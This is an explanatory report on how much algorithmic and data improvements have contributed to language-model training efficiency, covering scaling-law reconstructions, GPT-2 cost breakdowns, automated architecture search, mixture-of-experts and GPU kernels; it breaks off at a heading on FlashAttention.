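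For a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, less than one token per parameter. The Chinchilla rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. DeepMind's scaling law predicts a loss of 2.22 for the larger model and 2.12 for the smaller one. A developer using the Chinchilla rule could have reached a loss of 2.22 with 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a 3.7-fold gain in compute efficiency.

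This gain also depends on scale. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the two rules perform almost identically at around 10^19 FLOP, near the sizes that Kaplan's team could test. The gain is a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP and 7 at 10^23. Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted two years because it made little difference until training runs became huge, and exposing it took a series of expensive runs.

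### Adding up the gains

In the current version of the paper, the innovations together make training 3,360 times more efficient by 2023. Switching from LSTMs to transformers that still follow the Kaplan rule contributes a factor of 352, and replacing that rule with Chinchilla's contributes another 3.7. The remaining factor of about 2.6 comes from mixture-of-experts and the small changes in the ablation table.

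Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms, which give every doubling the same weight. The natural logarithm of the total gain, 3,360, is 8.12. The two scale-dependent changes contributed factors of 352 and 3.7, whose logarithms are 5.86 (72% of the total) and 1.31 (16%). Together they account for 88% of the gain.

The 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain is about 6.5 times the 3,360-fold total. Better data, better tokenisers (which split text into tokens) and many small innovations could account for the difference. A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years averages about 2.1-fold a year.

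Higher figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper still circulate. That version had totals of 6,930 for 2023 and 21,400 for 2025, and Ho took his rate of 2.23 times a year from the 2023 total. The abstract on the website of ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, still has 6,930.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

The final experiments ran for three days on eight GPUs of a type that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, and he calls the extrapolation from there "heroic". The fits give a 14-fold gain when the transformer's budget is 10^16 FLOP and a 1,400-fold gain when it is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. So a factor of 100 in the final answer comes from extending two straight lines far beyond the data.

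Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents a quarter larger or smaller. When they held the losses at 10^16 FLOP at their measured values, the total changed from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860. A cruder version of the test, which also changes the losses inside the measured range, gave totals from 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range is fairer because it is consistent with the data, but it still spans a factor of more than 70. The two large innovations accounted for most of the gain in every case.

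An error of that size in the exponents is quite possible. The fits give the exponents to within 0.001, but they don't show whether the LSTMs could have been trained better. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little about scaling LSTMs. Turning off dropout, a standard technique for LSTMs at the time, cut the loss of one of the paper's models from 6.5 to 5.9. If changing other settings would help as much, and would help larger models more, the transformer's real advantage is smaller than 352.

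The exponents also vary with the text and the tokeniser. Gundlach and colleagues measured about 0.09 for transformers, and DeepMind's Chinchilla study found 0.154. The reconstruction multiplies the transformer's gain from Gundlach and colleagues by the Chinchilla correction from DeepMind's study, which is convenient but not strictly consistent.

The paper also omits post-training and has no experiments on data. A commenter on Byrnes's essay listed many newer techniques missing from the paper, including a faster optimiser called Muon and the memory-saving attention in DeepSeek's models. Gundlach replied that these were important but fell outside the period under study. That is a reasonable defence, but it means that the 88% describes only the years up to 2023. Ho noted in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms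 cannot explain that improvement, since their gains grow only when compute does.

There seems to be good evidence that transformers scale better than LSTMs and that this explains much of the measured progress up to 2023. The estimated size of the effect could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### The case for data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters have credited algorithms with gains that came from better training data. His main example compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba. He says their architectures and training methods are almost the same, but Qwen3 is vastly better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on loosely filtered web pages, whereas Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Llama 2 could probably answer more questions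 about obscure old forum posts, but evaluations don't cover them.

He also points to spending. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI laboratories as far as he could tell. He admits that he is arguing from experience and offers no detailed evidence. He does propose training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on both 2022 and 2025 data, with the same compute, to see which change matters more.

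Patel and Han (2026) ran a larger version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one openly published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a gain of 12.0, and moving from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, gave a gain of 3.7.

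As in the ablations, the gains do not multiply. If they did, the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× would combine to 44×, but making both changes together gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years.

This is compatible with the findings of Gundlach and colleagues, who could explain most of their total with two changes unrelated to better text. Patel and Han's comparison leaves out both of the changes that account for the 88%, because it starts with GPT-2, which is already a transformer, and uses the best split between model size and data for every combination.

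The studies also measure different things. Ho and colleagues (2024), whose estimate the ablations were meant to explain, measured loss on fixed collections of text. Training on good textbooks does little to help a model predict old newspaper articles, but it can help a lot with exam questions. So data could explain most of the improvement on benchmarks even if it explains only a small part of the 22,000-fold gain measured by loss.

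Data gains may also shrink with scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste, while a large model can absorb mediocre text and would run out of material if developers filtered too strictly. In their results, the Pile, a varied collection from 2020, did worse than the 2019 text, probably because patents and computer code don't help with simple questions in ordinary English. The figure of 12.0 therefore depends a good deal on the tests they chose.

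Gundlach replied to the argument about data in a 2026 post, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. By his account, GPT-2's largest version probably trained on about 100 billion tokens, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later matched its score on one benchmark with fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered educational text. Better data may not explain all of this apparent three- to fourfold gain, because OpenAI had far less text and seems to have gone through it about ten times, while Karpathy's model was trained on each page once. Gundlach concludes that "it is not the data, but how you use it", and guesses that better text, with the amount held fixed, saved a factor of 2 to 4. He finds the case for data more convincing on specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

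The dispute is partly about definitions, since using text well could count as either data or method. The experiment by Patel and Han is the best public evidence on what has raised benchmark scores since 2019. It found that data contributed about three times as much as method at small scale. Nobody has published the same comparison at the scale of a leading model.

### Two breakdowns of the falling cost of GPT-2

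The cost of reproducing GPT-2 allows a check on all of this in dollars. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, sorts improvements into five categories:

- changes to the learning algorithm, such as architectures and optimisers, which he thinks have added at most a factor of 10 since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction
- techniques that let models handle long documents, which he considers important but cannot quantify
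- "optimisations" that fit a training run to particular hardware, which he thinks always run into a ceiling
- better data, including data that larger models generate
- changes such as learning from human feedback or reasoning at length, which he does not count as efficiency

A commenter disputed the last category, arguing that a small model with such training can match a larger one without it. Researchers usually calculate a compute-equivalent gain for post-training from this kind of comparison, so the objection seems right.

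The categories make double counting easier to spot. Suppose a laboratory buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The laboratory may record a 1.5-fold gain, but an outsider who has already counted the new chips at the usual utilisation should not count the recovery as a further gain. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's estimate of a fourfold gain a year includes gains of this kind.

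Training GPT-2 took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices at $8 an hour each, for a total of about $43,000. In early 2026, Karpathy's nanochat program matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, using eight H100s for three hours. The cost fell by a factor of 589, which Byrnes rounds to 600 and splits into factors of 6, 5, 2.5 and 8. Gundlach breaks down an earlier reproduction, which cost Karpathy $672 in 2024.

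| | Byrnes | Gundlach |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost | $43,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of the reproduction | $73 | $672 |
| Fall in cost | about 600 | 74 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 11 |
| Fewer FLOP | 40 (algorithms 5, data 8) | 3 |
| Gains outside FLOP | 2.5 | 2.25 |

The two numbers in the last row have different origins, so their similarity may not reflect real agreement. Byrnes proposed his as one plausible way to reach 600. Gundlach's is the remainder from a division (50,000 ÷ 11 ÷ 3 ÷ 672 = 2.25), so an error in any other number changes it. With an original cost of $43,000 instead of $50,000, it becomes 1.9. If GPT-2 went through its text 20 times, as Epoch AI's database assumes, rather than ten, the saving in FLOP doubles to 6 and the remainder falls to 1.1, which would mean that five years of work on faster code had achieved almost nothing.

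The hardware factor is too high because Gundlach takes an H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second. That figure, from Nvidia, assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. Ordinary training doesn't meet that condition, so the usable peak is about half as high. Correcting this cuts the hardware gain from 11-fold to 5.5-fold and doubles the remainder to 4.5-fold.

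A rough calculation of utilisation supports a number above 2.25. GPT-2's largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, so training it on 100 billion tokens would have taken about 9 × 10^20 FLOP. The 32 devices could have done 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, which implies 11% utilisation. Karpathy's 2024 run needed about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, and its $672 bought roughly 7 × 10^20 FLOP at the usable peak, which implies 39%. The gain outside FLOP would then be about 3.5, or 1.8 if GPT-2 saw twice as much text. Gundlach warns that the prices and the number of passes could be wrong by a factor of four, so the evidence supports only a rough range of 1 to 5.

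Prices support the hardware factor in Byrnes's breakdown. At nanochat's price of about $3 an hour, an H100 delivers 6.2 times as much usable arithmetic per dollar as the older devices did. Algorithms, optimisations and data must then supply a combined factor of about 95, but prices don't determine how it splits among them. If better text contributed only 2 to 4, as Gundlach guesses, the other two must have contributed 24 to 48, at least twice what Byrnes allows them. Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 15 for data and recipes, which would leave about 6 for optimisations. Byrnes's numbers show that a factor of 600 is consistent with modest algorithmic progress, but they don't establish that the progress was modest.

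### What scale dependence implies for future gains

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen to progress if training compute stopped growing. It uses figures from the earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers whose compute kept growing, but only 155-fold for a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The compute needed for a given level of performance therefore halved about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. (Gundlach and colleagues spread the 155-fold gain over 2012–2023, which makes the second figure 18 months.) The fits in the current version of their paper give a similar gain at 10^18 FLOP, and nearly all of it comes from one change, the switch to transformers. Without that switch, the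 gain is less than 3-fold.

Forecasters should therefore expect slower progress if compute is scarce. The case for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves rapidly on a fixed stock of chips, is also weaker.

Forethought also sees an argument for expecting more progress. If each increase in compute makes new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, the record at 10^18 or 10^23 FLOP is a poor guide to what researchers will find at 10^27. An idea that gives a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain at a much larger scale. Better methods should also become easier to notice as compute grows. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a bad implementation would now beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it.

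The argument for slower progress rests on a measurement with wide error bars, and it applies where compute is fixed. The argument for faster progress is mostly a reason to be less confident in past rates, and it requires that compute keep growing, or at least that it has reached a scale researchers have not yet explored. A forecaster who expects training runs to keep growing has little reason to lower an estimate of total progress, but should not assume that algorithmic progress would continue if compute stopped growing.

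The distinction also matters for regulation. One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP and restrict research on algorithms, because its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. If much of that fall depended on growing compute, a limit on compute would stay effective for longer than they expect, and restricting research would be less necessary. Conversely, a government that let training runs grow would probably find it hard to suppress new algorithms.

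These results all concern pre-training loss, and post-training may behave differently. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, probably depends on scale too, because a model that never succeeds gets no rewards to learn from. Unlike for the LSTM and the transformer, there is no published curve of gain against compute for reinforcement learning.

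## Testing whether a new architecture will help at large scale

Researchers usually look for better architectures by training small models, because a full-size run costs too much to repeat for every idea. But small tests would have undervalued the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, whose gains grow with scale. They can also overvalue a change, because many changes help a small model but do little for a large one.

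### How architecture search works

An automated search has four parts: a space of possible designs, a way to propose candidates, a test that takes little compute, and a rule for choosing which candidates to keep. In classic neural architecture search, researchers define the space in advance by dividing the network into slots and listing the alternatives for each, such as different kinds of layer. Ten slots with five alternatives each allow 5^10, or about 9.8 million, designs.

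An algorithm then picks designs from this space. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) gives three common examples. Random search picks alternatives at random. Regularised evolution makes small changes to good designs and discards the oldest designs. Differentiable search puts all the alternatives into one network and learns how much weight to give each.

The test takes little compute because it uses a small model and little text. Cutting both the parameters and the tokens tenfold reduces the compute a hundredfold. In an evolutionary search, the designs that score best become the starting points for the next round.

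Barret Zoph and Quoc Le did much to start the field in 2016, when they trained one neural network to propose designs for another by rewarding it for designs that scored well. Google researchers later used evolution to modify the transformer, producing the Evolved Transformer in 2019 and Primer in 2021. One of Primer's changes, squaring the output of a simple function inside each layer, is used in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest discussed below. But automated search seems to have contributed little to leading language models. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. Humans designed all the examples he highlights, which include the transformer, AdamW and FlashAttention.

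A fixed search space is a serious limitation because the search can only combine parts that somebody has already listed. Language models avoid this by writing new architecture code. However, *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models struggle to write complex designs that run, and that their proposals lean towards a narrow set of familiar patterns.

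### What recent searches tried to improve

Two recent searches aimed to improve linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. During inference, the model also keeps a cache of data about every earlier token. Linear attention replaces the cache with a matrix S of fixed size, which serves as the model's memory of the text.

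Each token produces a key k, a value v and a query q. The simplest version stores a token by adding vkᵀ to S, and reads the memory by computing Sq. DeltaNet, a more careful version, looks up what S already holds under the key and writes only a correction:

S_new = S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

β sets the size of the correction. Suppose the memory holds 5 under a key of length 1, and the new value is 7. The simplest version adds the two to get 12, while DeltaNet with β = 1 replaces the 5 with 7.

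Later designs mostly refine how the memory discards old information. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) makes old entries fade at a learned rate. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) lets different channels of the memory fade at different rates, and Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2) controls erasing separately from writing. Hybrid models such as Jamba combine layers that use a fixed-size memory with layers that use ordinary attention. If three in every four layers use a fixed-size memory, the cache for a long text is a quarter as large as it would be with ordinary attention in every layer.

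In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025), Xu, Liu and colleagues built ASI-Arch, a system in which language models propose a change to the DeltaNet architecture, write the code, train the resulting model and analyse its results to guide the next round. They trained 1,773 candidates with 20 million parameters on a billion tokens each, and 1,350 of these beat DeltaNet. The team retrained about 150 at 340 million parameters, found 105 that beat existing designs, and trained five of those at 1.3 billion parameters. The best of the five averaged 52.0% on 14 tests, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, another human-designed architecture.

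Researchers search at small scale because each run takes far less compute. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, all 1,773 small runs together took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. A single run with 1.3 billion parameters and 15 billion tokens took more than half that amount.

*ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same counts, 1,773 rounds and 105 successful designs, so it appears to describe the same search rather than an independent replication. Xu and colleagues did rerun their pipeline twice with another language model, collecting 120 results each time. The best scores differed by about 3%, so the search seems repeatable at small scale. They also had a language model classify the origin of each idea. It attributed about half of the ideas to human papers and only 10% to the system's own invention. Among the 105 successful designs, the share attributed to the system's own invention was 7%.

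Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, ran a smaller search with a newer model. They used 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as agents and gave each a background in a different discipline, such as adaptive filtering. In 80 rounds, the agents produced 63 designs that the team trained at 150 million parameters. The best, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds to GDN2's matrix a vector of information that every query receives, and the matrix then corrects the remaining error. Without the disciplinary backgrounds, the best design improved on GDN2 by about half as much, but this comparison rests on one search of each kind.

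Karpathy's autoresearch lets an agent edit about 630 lines of training code. The agent keeps a change if the model's loss falls after a short run. Kahn reports in *The Karpathy Loop* (2026) that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found about 20 changes that helped. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent worked on a 12-layer version of nanochat, and the same changes cut the time a 24-layer version needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

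Critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning that laboratories have used for years. He replied that the older methods were far weaker because they could not write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments. An agent can change anything in the code, but *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, from Garry's List, lists changes kept from a run of 83 experiments, and most of them are to settings such as learning rates and batch size, which older methods could also tune.

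| Search | What it changed | Size during the search | Baseline | Largest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Linear attention | 20 million parameters | DeltaNet | 1.3 billion parameters, by the same team |
| Liu and colleagues | Linear attention | 150 million parameters | GDN2 | 1.3 billion parameters, by the same team |
| Karpathy's autoresearch | Design and training settings | 12 layers, about the size of GPT-1 | Earlier nanochat | 24 layers, about the size of GPT-2, by Karpathy |

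### How to check a claimed gain

To check a claim that a new architecture will help at large scale, a forecaster can ask whether the researchers tuned the baseline as carefully as the new design and gave both the same compute. The forecaster can also ask whether they tested several model sizes and fitted a trend across them, checked performance on real tasks, and measured time as well as FLOP.

An untuned baseline makes a new design look better than it is. According to adlrocha in *Auto-research*, skilled researchers had spent months tuning nanochat, yet an agent still found an 11% improvement in two days. A team that spent those two days tuning a new architecture and then compared it with the old nanochat could have reported an 11% gain even if the architecture contributed nothing. Liu and colleagues gave every design the same optimiser settings, which is simple but may favour designs that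 suit those settings.

Comparing designs on equal amounts of text can hide a difference in compute. At 1.3 billion parameters, GDN2 needs about 15% more FLOP per token than GDN, so Liu and colleagues trained GDN on 100 billion tokens and GDN2 on only 87 billion. With equal text, GDN2 would have used about 15% more compute, and some of its apparent advantage would have come from that.

The best design at one size may not be the best at another. In Xu and colleagues' results, the design that most improved on Gated DeltaNet's loss at 20 million parameters did so by 0.26. At 340 million parameters, it improved the loss by only 0.03, while the best designs improved it by more than 0.07. Some shrinkage is natural because larger models are closer to the floor, the lowest achievable loss. But even as a share of the gap between Gated DeltaNet's loss and a floor of 1.9, the improvement fell from 10%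 to 2%.

Batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update, is a clearer case. The biggest gain adlrocha describes in autoresearch's short runs came from halving the batch size, which allows more updates in the time available. Karpathy had chosen nanochat's batch size of half a million tokens using 12-layer models, but doubling it made a 26-layer model train 5% faster, according to a copy of nanochat's leaderboard hosted by Mintlify. Improvements must work across model sizes to qualify for the leaderboard.

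Once there are measurements at several sizes, the next step is to fit a line to the logarithm of the gain against the logarithm of compute. Suppose a new design has a gain of 1.5 at 10^18 FLOP and 1.2 at 10^21:

1. The slope is ln(1.2/1.5) ÷ ln(10^21/10^18), or −0.032.
2. At 10^26 FLOP, the predicted gain is 1.2 × (10^5)^(−0.032), or about 0.83.
3. The gain reaches 1 at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and beyond that the old design is better.

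A forecaster who averaged the two measurements would expect a gain of 1.35 at every scale. But the extrapolation depends heavily on each measurement. If the second had been 1.3, the predicted gain at 10^26 FLOP would be about 1.02. Two points also cannot show whether the trend is a straight line, so measuring at four or five sizes is much better.

An architecture search that rewards only lower loss can favour designs that are worse at some tasks. When Liu and colleagues ran a second search this way, its best design was much better at predicting the last words of passages in LAMBADA, a set of stories, but worse at answering common-sense questions and finding facts planted in long texts.

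Scores on the tests that guided the search also overstate how good the winning design is, because the winner of many noisy comparisons has usually been lucky. The best design from Xu and colleagues beat DeltaNet by 1.5 percentage points on the eight accuracy tests used during the search, but by only 0.25 points on six new ones. Gated DeltaNet, which is meant to improve on DeltaNet, scored 0.6 points below it on the average of all 14 tests. Differences of less than a point could therefore be mostly noise.

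CFDN's lead over GDN2 shows a similar decline. In the quick retrieval test used during the search, CFDN scored 50% and GDN2 scored 29%. In the full test, which uses a different scoring method, CFDN led by 4 points at 150 million parameters and by 0.4 points at 1.3 billion.

Finally, a design that saves FLOP can still take longer to train. ASI-Arch's five finalists processed 18–32% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet on the same hardware, and needed 42–99% more memory. In the time the finalists took to train on 15 billion tokens, DeltaNet could have trained on 18 to 22 billion. Liu and colleagues avoided most of this problem by rejecting any design whose training steps took at least 1.2 times as long as GDN2's.

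Their comparison is the better controlled of the two, and it shows how much recent linear attention designs differ in practice. The table uses perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

| Design at 1.3 billion parameters | Training tokens (billions) | WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | Common-sense tests | Planted facts found | Retrieval from real texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
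| GDN | 100 | 16.27 | 53.7% | 55.0% | 33.2% |
| KDA | 99 | 16.05 | 53.9% | 59.1% | 32.5% |
| GDN2 | 87 | 16.05 | 52.7% | 66.9% | 32.5% |
| CFDN | 87 | 15.74 | 54.5% | 67.3% | 33.4% |

GDN2 is much better than GDN at finding planted facts but slightly worse at common-sense questions and at retrieval from real texts. CFDN is best in every column, but its perplexity lead over GDN2 falls from 3.1% at 150 million parameters to 1.9% at 1.3 billion. The GDN run used about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/100,000 of the compute used in the largest training runs. These results are a good reason to test CFDN at larger sizes, but weak evidence that a leading model would benefit.

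### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. On the main track, contestants use eight H100 chips to train a model with at most about 124 million active parameters to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The rules in *modded nanogpt*, a copy of the contest's code from early 2025, let contestants change the batch size or the attention structure but not the stream of training text. Runs must also reach the target loss on average, because repeated runs of the same code give slightly different losses.

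This matters because the improvements are so small that one lucky run could easily look like a new record. If the loss above the floor is about 1.6 and shrinks with compute at DeepMind's exponent of 0.15, a 0.005 difference in loss is equivalent to about a 2% difference in compute.

METR (2026), which evaluates the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 training-speed records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. If every record had helped equally, each would have made training about 4.6% faster. One record gained 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a ready-made attention library, while many others gained much less. A post collected by Backlist (2026) reports that a new record in June 2026 cut the time from 79.7 to 77.3 seconds, or 3%.

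Early records came mostly from changes to the architecture. Attention and parallelism became more important later, followed by optimisers and kernels. Gundlach used a language model to sort the records and found that architecture contributed most overall. His architecture category includes modest changes such as skip connections, which let information bypass a layer.

METR also sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques imported from papers or libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun for 1.6. Much of the 31-fold gain therefore came from catching up with existing research. The factor of 1.6 over 22 months, or about 1.3 a year, is a better measure of what participants discovered during the contest than the total gain.

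Gundlach estimates that FLOP efficiency improved 1.6-fold a year. The records begin in 2024, but he spreads the gain over 2019–2026 because he treats the starting code as a stand-in for GPT-2's methods from 2019. At 1.61-fold a year, the gain over seven years is 28-fold. Over the contest's 22 months, the same gain would be about 6-fold a year. The lower rate is more sensible for estimating long-run progress, because researchers had developed many of the imported techniques before the contest began.

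His estimate is suspiciously close, he says, to the 1.58 a year that he and his colleagues had found for models at 10^18 FLOP. The match is probably partly a coincidence, because the earlier figure includes the switch to transformers, while the speedrun started with a transformer. For 2019–2023, which both estimates cover, his earlier experiments imply a total gain of 2.85 and the speedrun rate implies 6.77.

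Gains that did not come from reducing FLOP, such as higher utilisation, contributed only about 1.1× over the whole contest. Such gains may be larger elsewhere, because the contest's starting code already included FlashAttention and other optimisations, which left contestants less to improve. METR reports a separate estimate by Whitfill of a 707-fold speed-up since 2019 on fixed hardware, with FLOP efficiency growing 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Those figures imply that faster processing, including the move to lower-precision arithmetic, contributed a factor of roughly 17 to 26.

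Some speedrun techniques work at much larger scale. Muon, an optimiser introduced in the third record, was used to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large open-weight models. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), says many of nanochat's improvements also came from the speedrun.

Other techniques probably won't transfer to larger models. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some are unlikely to scale. Gundlach found slightly larger gains in smaller models, and suspects that some tricks work only at one size. But the gains were similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so most of the progress isn't limited to the smallest models.

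AI agents share the credit for four of the 77 records. METR judged these contributions fairly shallow, but similar to recent human ones. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which human contestants had missed. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* reported a larger trial on a separate track, where contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings. Agents carried out about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using 14,000 chip-hours, and reduced the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. They beat the best human result, but used a lot of compute for a small gain at small scale.

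### Mixture-of-experts at large scale

Mixture-of-experts is a better test of large-scale gains because developers already use it in some of the largest open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. An ordinary "dense" transformer uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part of a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

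A small component called the router chooses the experts:

1. It multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix, which gives a score for each expert.
2. It selects the few experts with the highest scores.
3. The selected experts process the token, and the layer adds their outputs together, weighted by the scores.

Suppose a model has 4 billion shared parameters and the equivalent of 64 experts with 1 billion parameters each, and the router picks four for each token. The model has 68 billion parameters, but each token uses only 8 billion. Training takes about 48 billion FLOP per token, compared with 408 billion for a dense model of the same total size.

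The compute saving at equal performance is smaller than this 8.5-fold ratio, because a mixture-of-experts model usually performs worse than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. The model also has hardware demands that FLOP counts leave out. The chips must hold all 68 billion parameters in memory and send tokens to the chips that hold the right experts. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, some chips sit idle and the other experts get little training, so developers add rules that spread the tokens more evenly.

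Gundlach and colleagues used a factor of 2 for the gain from mixture-of-experts at every scale. Forethought argues that this is too low, citing two papers that find the gain grows with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP.

The last two estimates can't lie on the same curve, because the gain would then fall from 20 at 10^20 FLOP to 7 at 10^22 FLOP. If the gain instead keeps growing from 20, the papers' estimates at 10^22 FLOP differ by a factor of almost three or more. The gap could come from differences in the number and size of the experts, the quality of the dense baseline, or how each team extrapolated from smaller runs. The same weaknesses affect claims about new attention designs.

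The disagreement greatly affects the reconstruction of past progress. Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3,360 counts mixture-of-experts as a factor of 2. A factor of 7 would raise the total to about 11,800, and a factor of 20 to about 33,600, well above the 22,000-fold gain they were trying to explain. A large enough factor could therefore close the gap between their experiments and the observational estimate without any contribution from better data.

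The evidence that mixture-of-experts helps more at larger scale is stronger than the evidence for how much more. Two papers find this trend but estimate its size differently, and developers have adopted the architecture despite the extra memory and communication it requires. A forecast of a 2x gain looks too low at the largest scales, but 20x is hard to rely on until someone reconciles the estimates.

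### The compute needed to discover an innovation

If new architectures show their value only at large scale, discovering them might require huge amounts of compute. Barnett tested this by estimating the computing resources used to develop the 36 innovations in his catalogue. For each one, he added up the FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the combined speed of the chips that ran them.

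Many innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments for the 2017 transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly what it now takes to match GPT-2 with nanochat, and ran on a machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, often because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, which their inventors could check without training a whole model. These innovations could still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training data structures across many chips, used hardware that could perform a combined 50,000 trillion operations per second, equivalent to about 50 H100s.

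Among innovations that did need substantial training, the FLOP used in experiments grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Compute per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the cost of these experiments nearly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation would need about ten years to perform that many operations.

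Barnett also found that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more FLOP than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips probably won't do so either.

His figures leave out failed experiments and the earlier research that an innovation built on, so they are a lower bound on the compute researchers used. However, researchers with less compute might have worked more efficiently. The figures also cover only published work and pre-training.

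A more important omission is the compute used for later tests at large scale, which many of the original papers did not include. The transformer's inventors could discover it with eight chips, but other researchers needed far larger runs to learn how much it would eventually help. Counting innovations also gives a small improvement to normalisation the same weight as the transformer. Even if half of the innovations were possible under a compute limit, they could account for much less than half of the total gain, because the most valuable changes depend on scale.

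## Turning a faster kernel into an end-to-end saving

A faster kernel is easier to check than a new architecture. An engineer can run the old and new versions on the same inputs, time both and confirm that their outputs agree, without training a model. How much time the kernel will save over a whole training run is harder to predict, because the run contains many other operations that take as long as before.

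### Why chips wait for data

A GPU has a large main memory and much smaller, faster memories next to its arithmetic units. It has to move numbers from one to the other before it can use them, and in memory-bound work the move takes longer than the arithmetic. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, use a standard formula for the shortest time an operation could take:

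shortest time = the larger of (FLOP ÷ peak speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from main memory. Large matrix multiplications reuse each number enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, but adding two lists of numbers does not.

A better kernel can't make the parameter update in training much faster, for example, unless it moves fewer bytes. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) timed this update for a model with 14.7 billion parameters on Nvidia's A100, an older chip. By their count, the chip moves 6 bytes per parameter, or 88 gigabytes in total. At 1.5 terabytes a second that should take 59 milliseconds, and they measured 56.

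Engineers often reduce memory traffic by fusion, which means combining several operations in one kernel. Suppose a network multiplies a one-gigabyte list of numbers by a constant, then applies a function to each result. Two separate kernels would each read and write the whole list, moving 4 gigabytes in total. A fused kernel reads each number once, does both calculations and writes the result, so it moves 2 gigabytes and produces the same answer in about half the time.

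### How FlashAttention works

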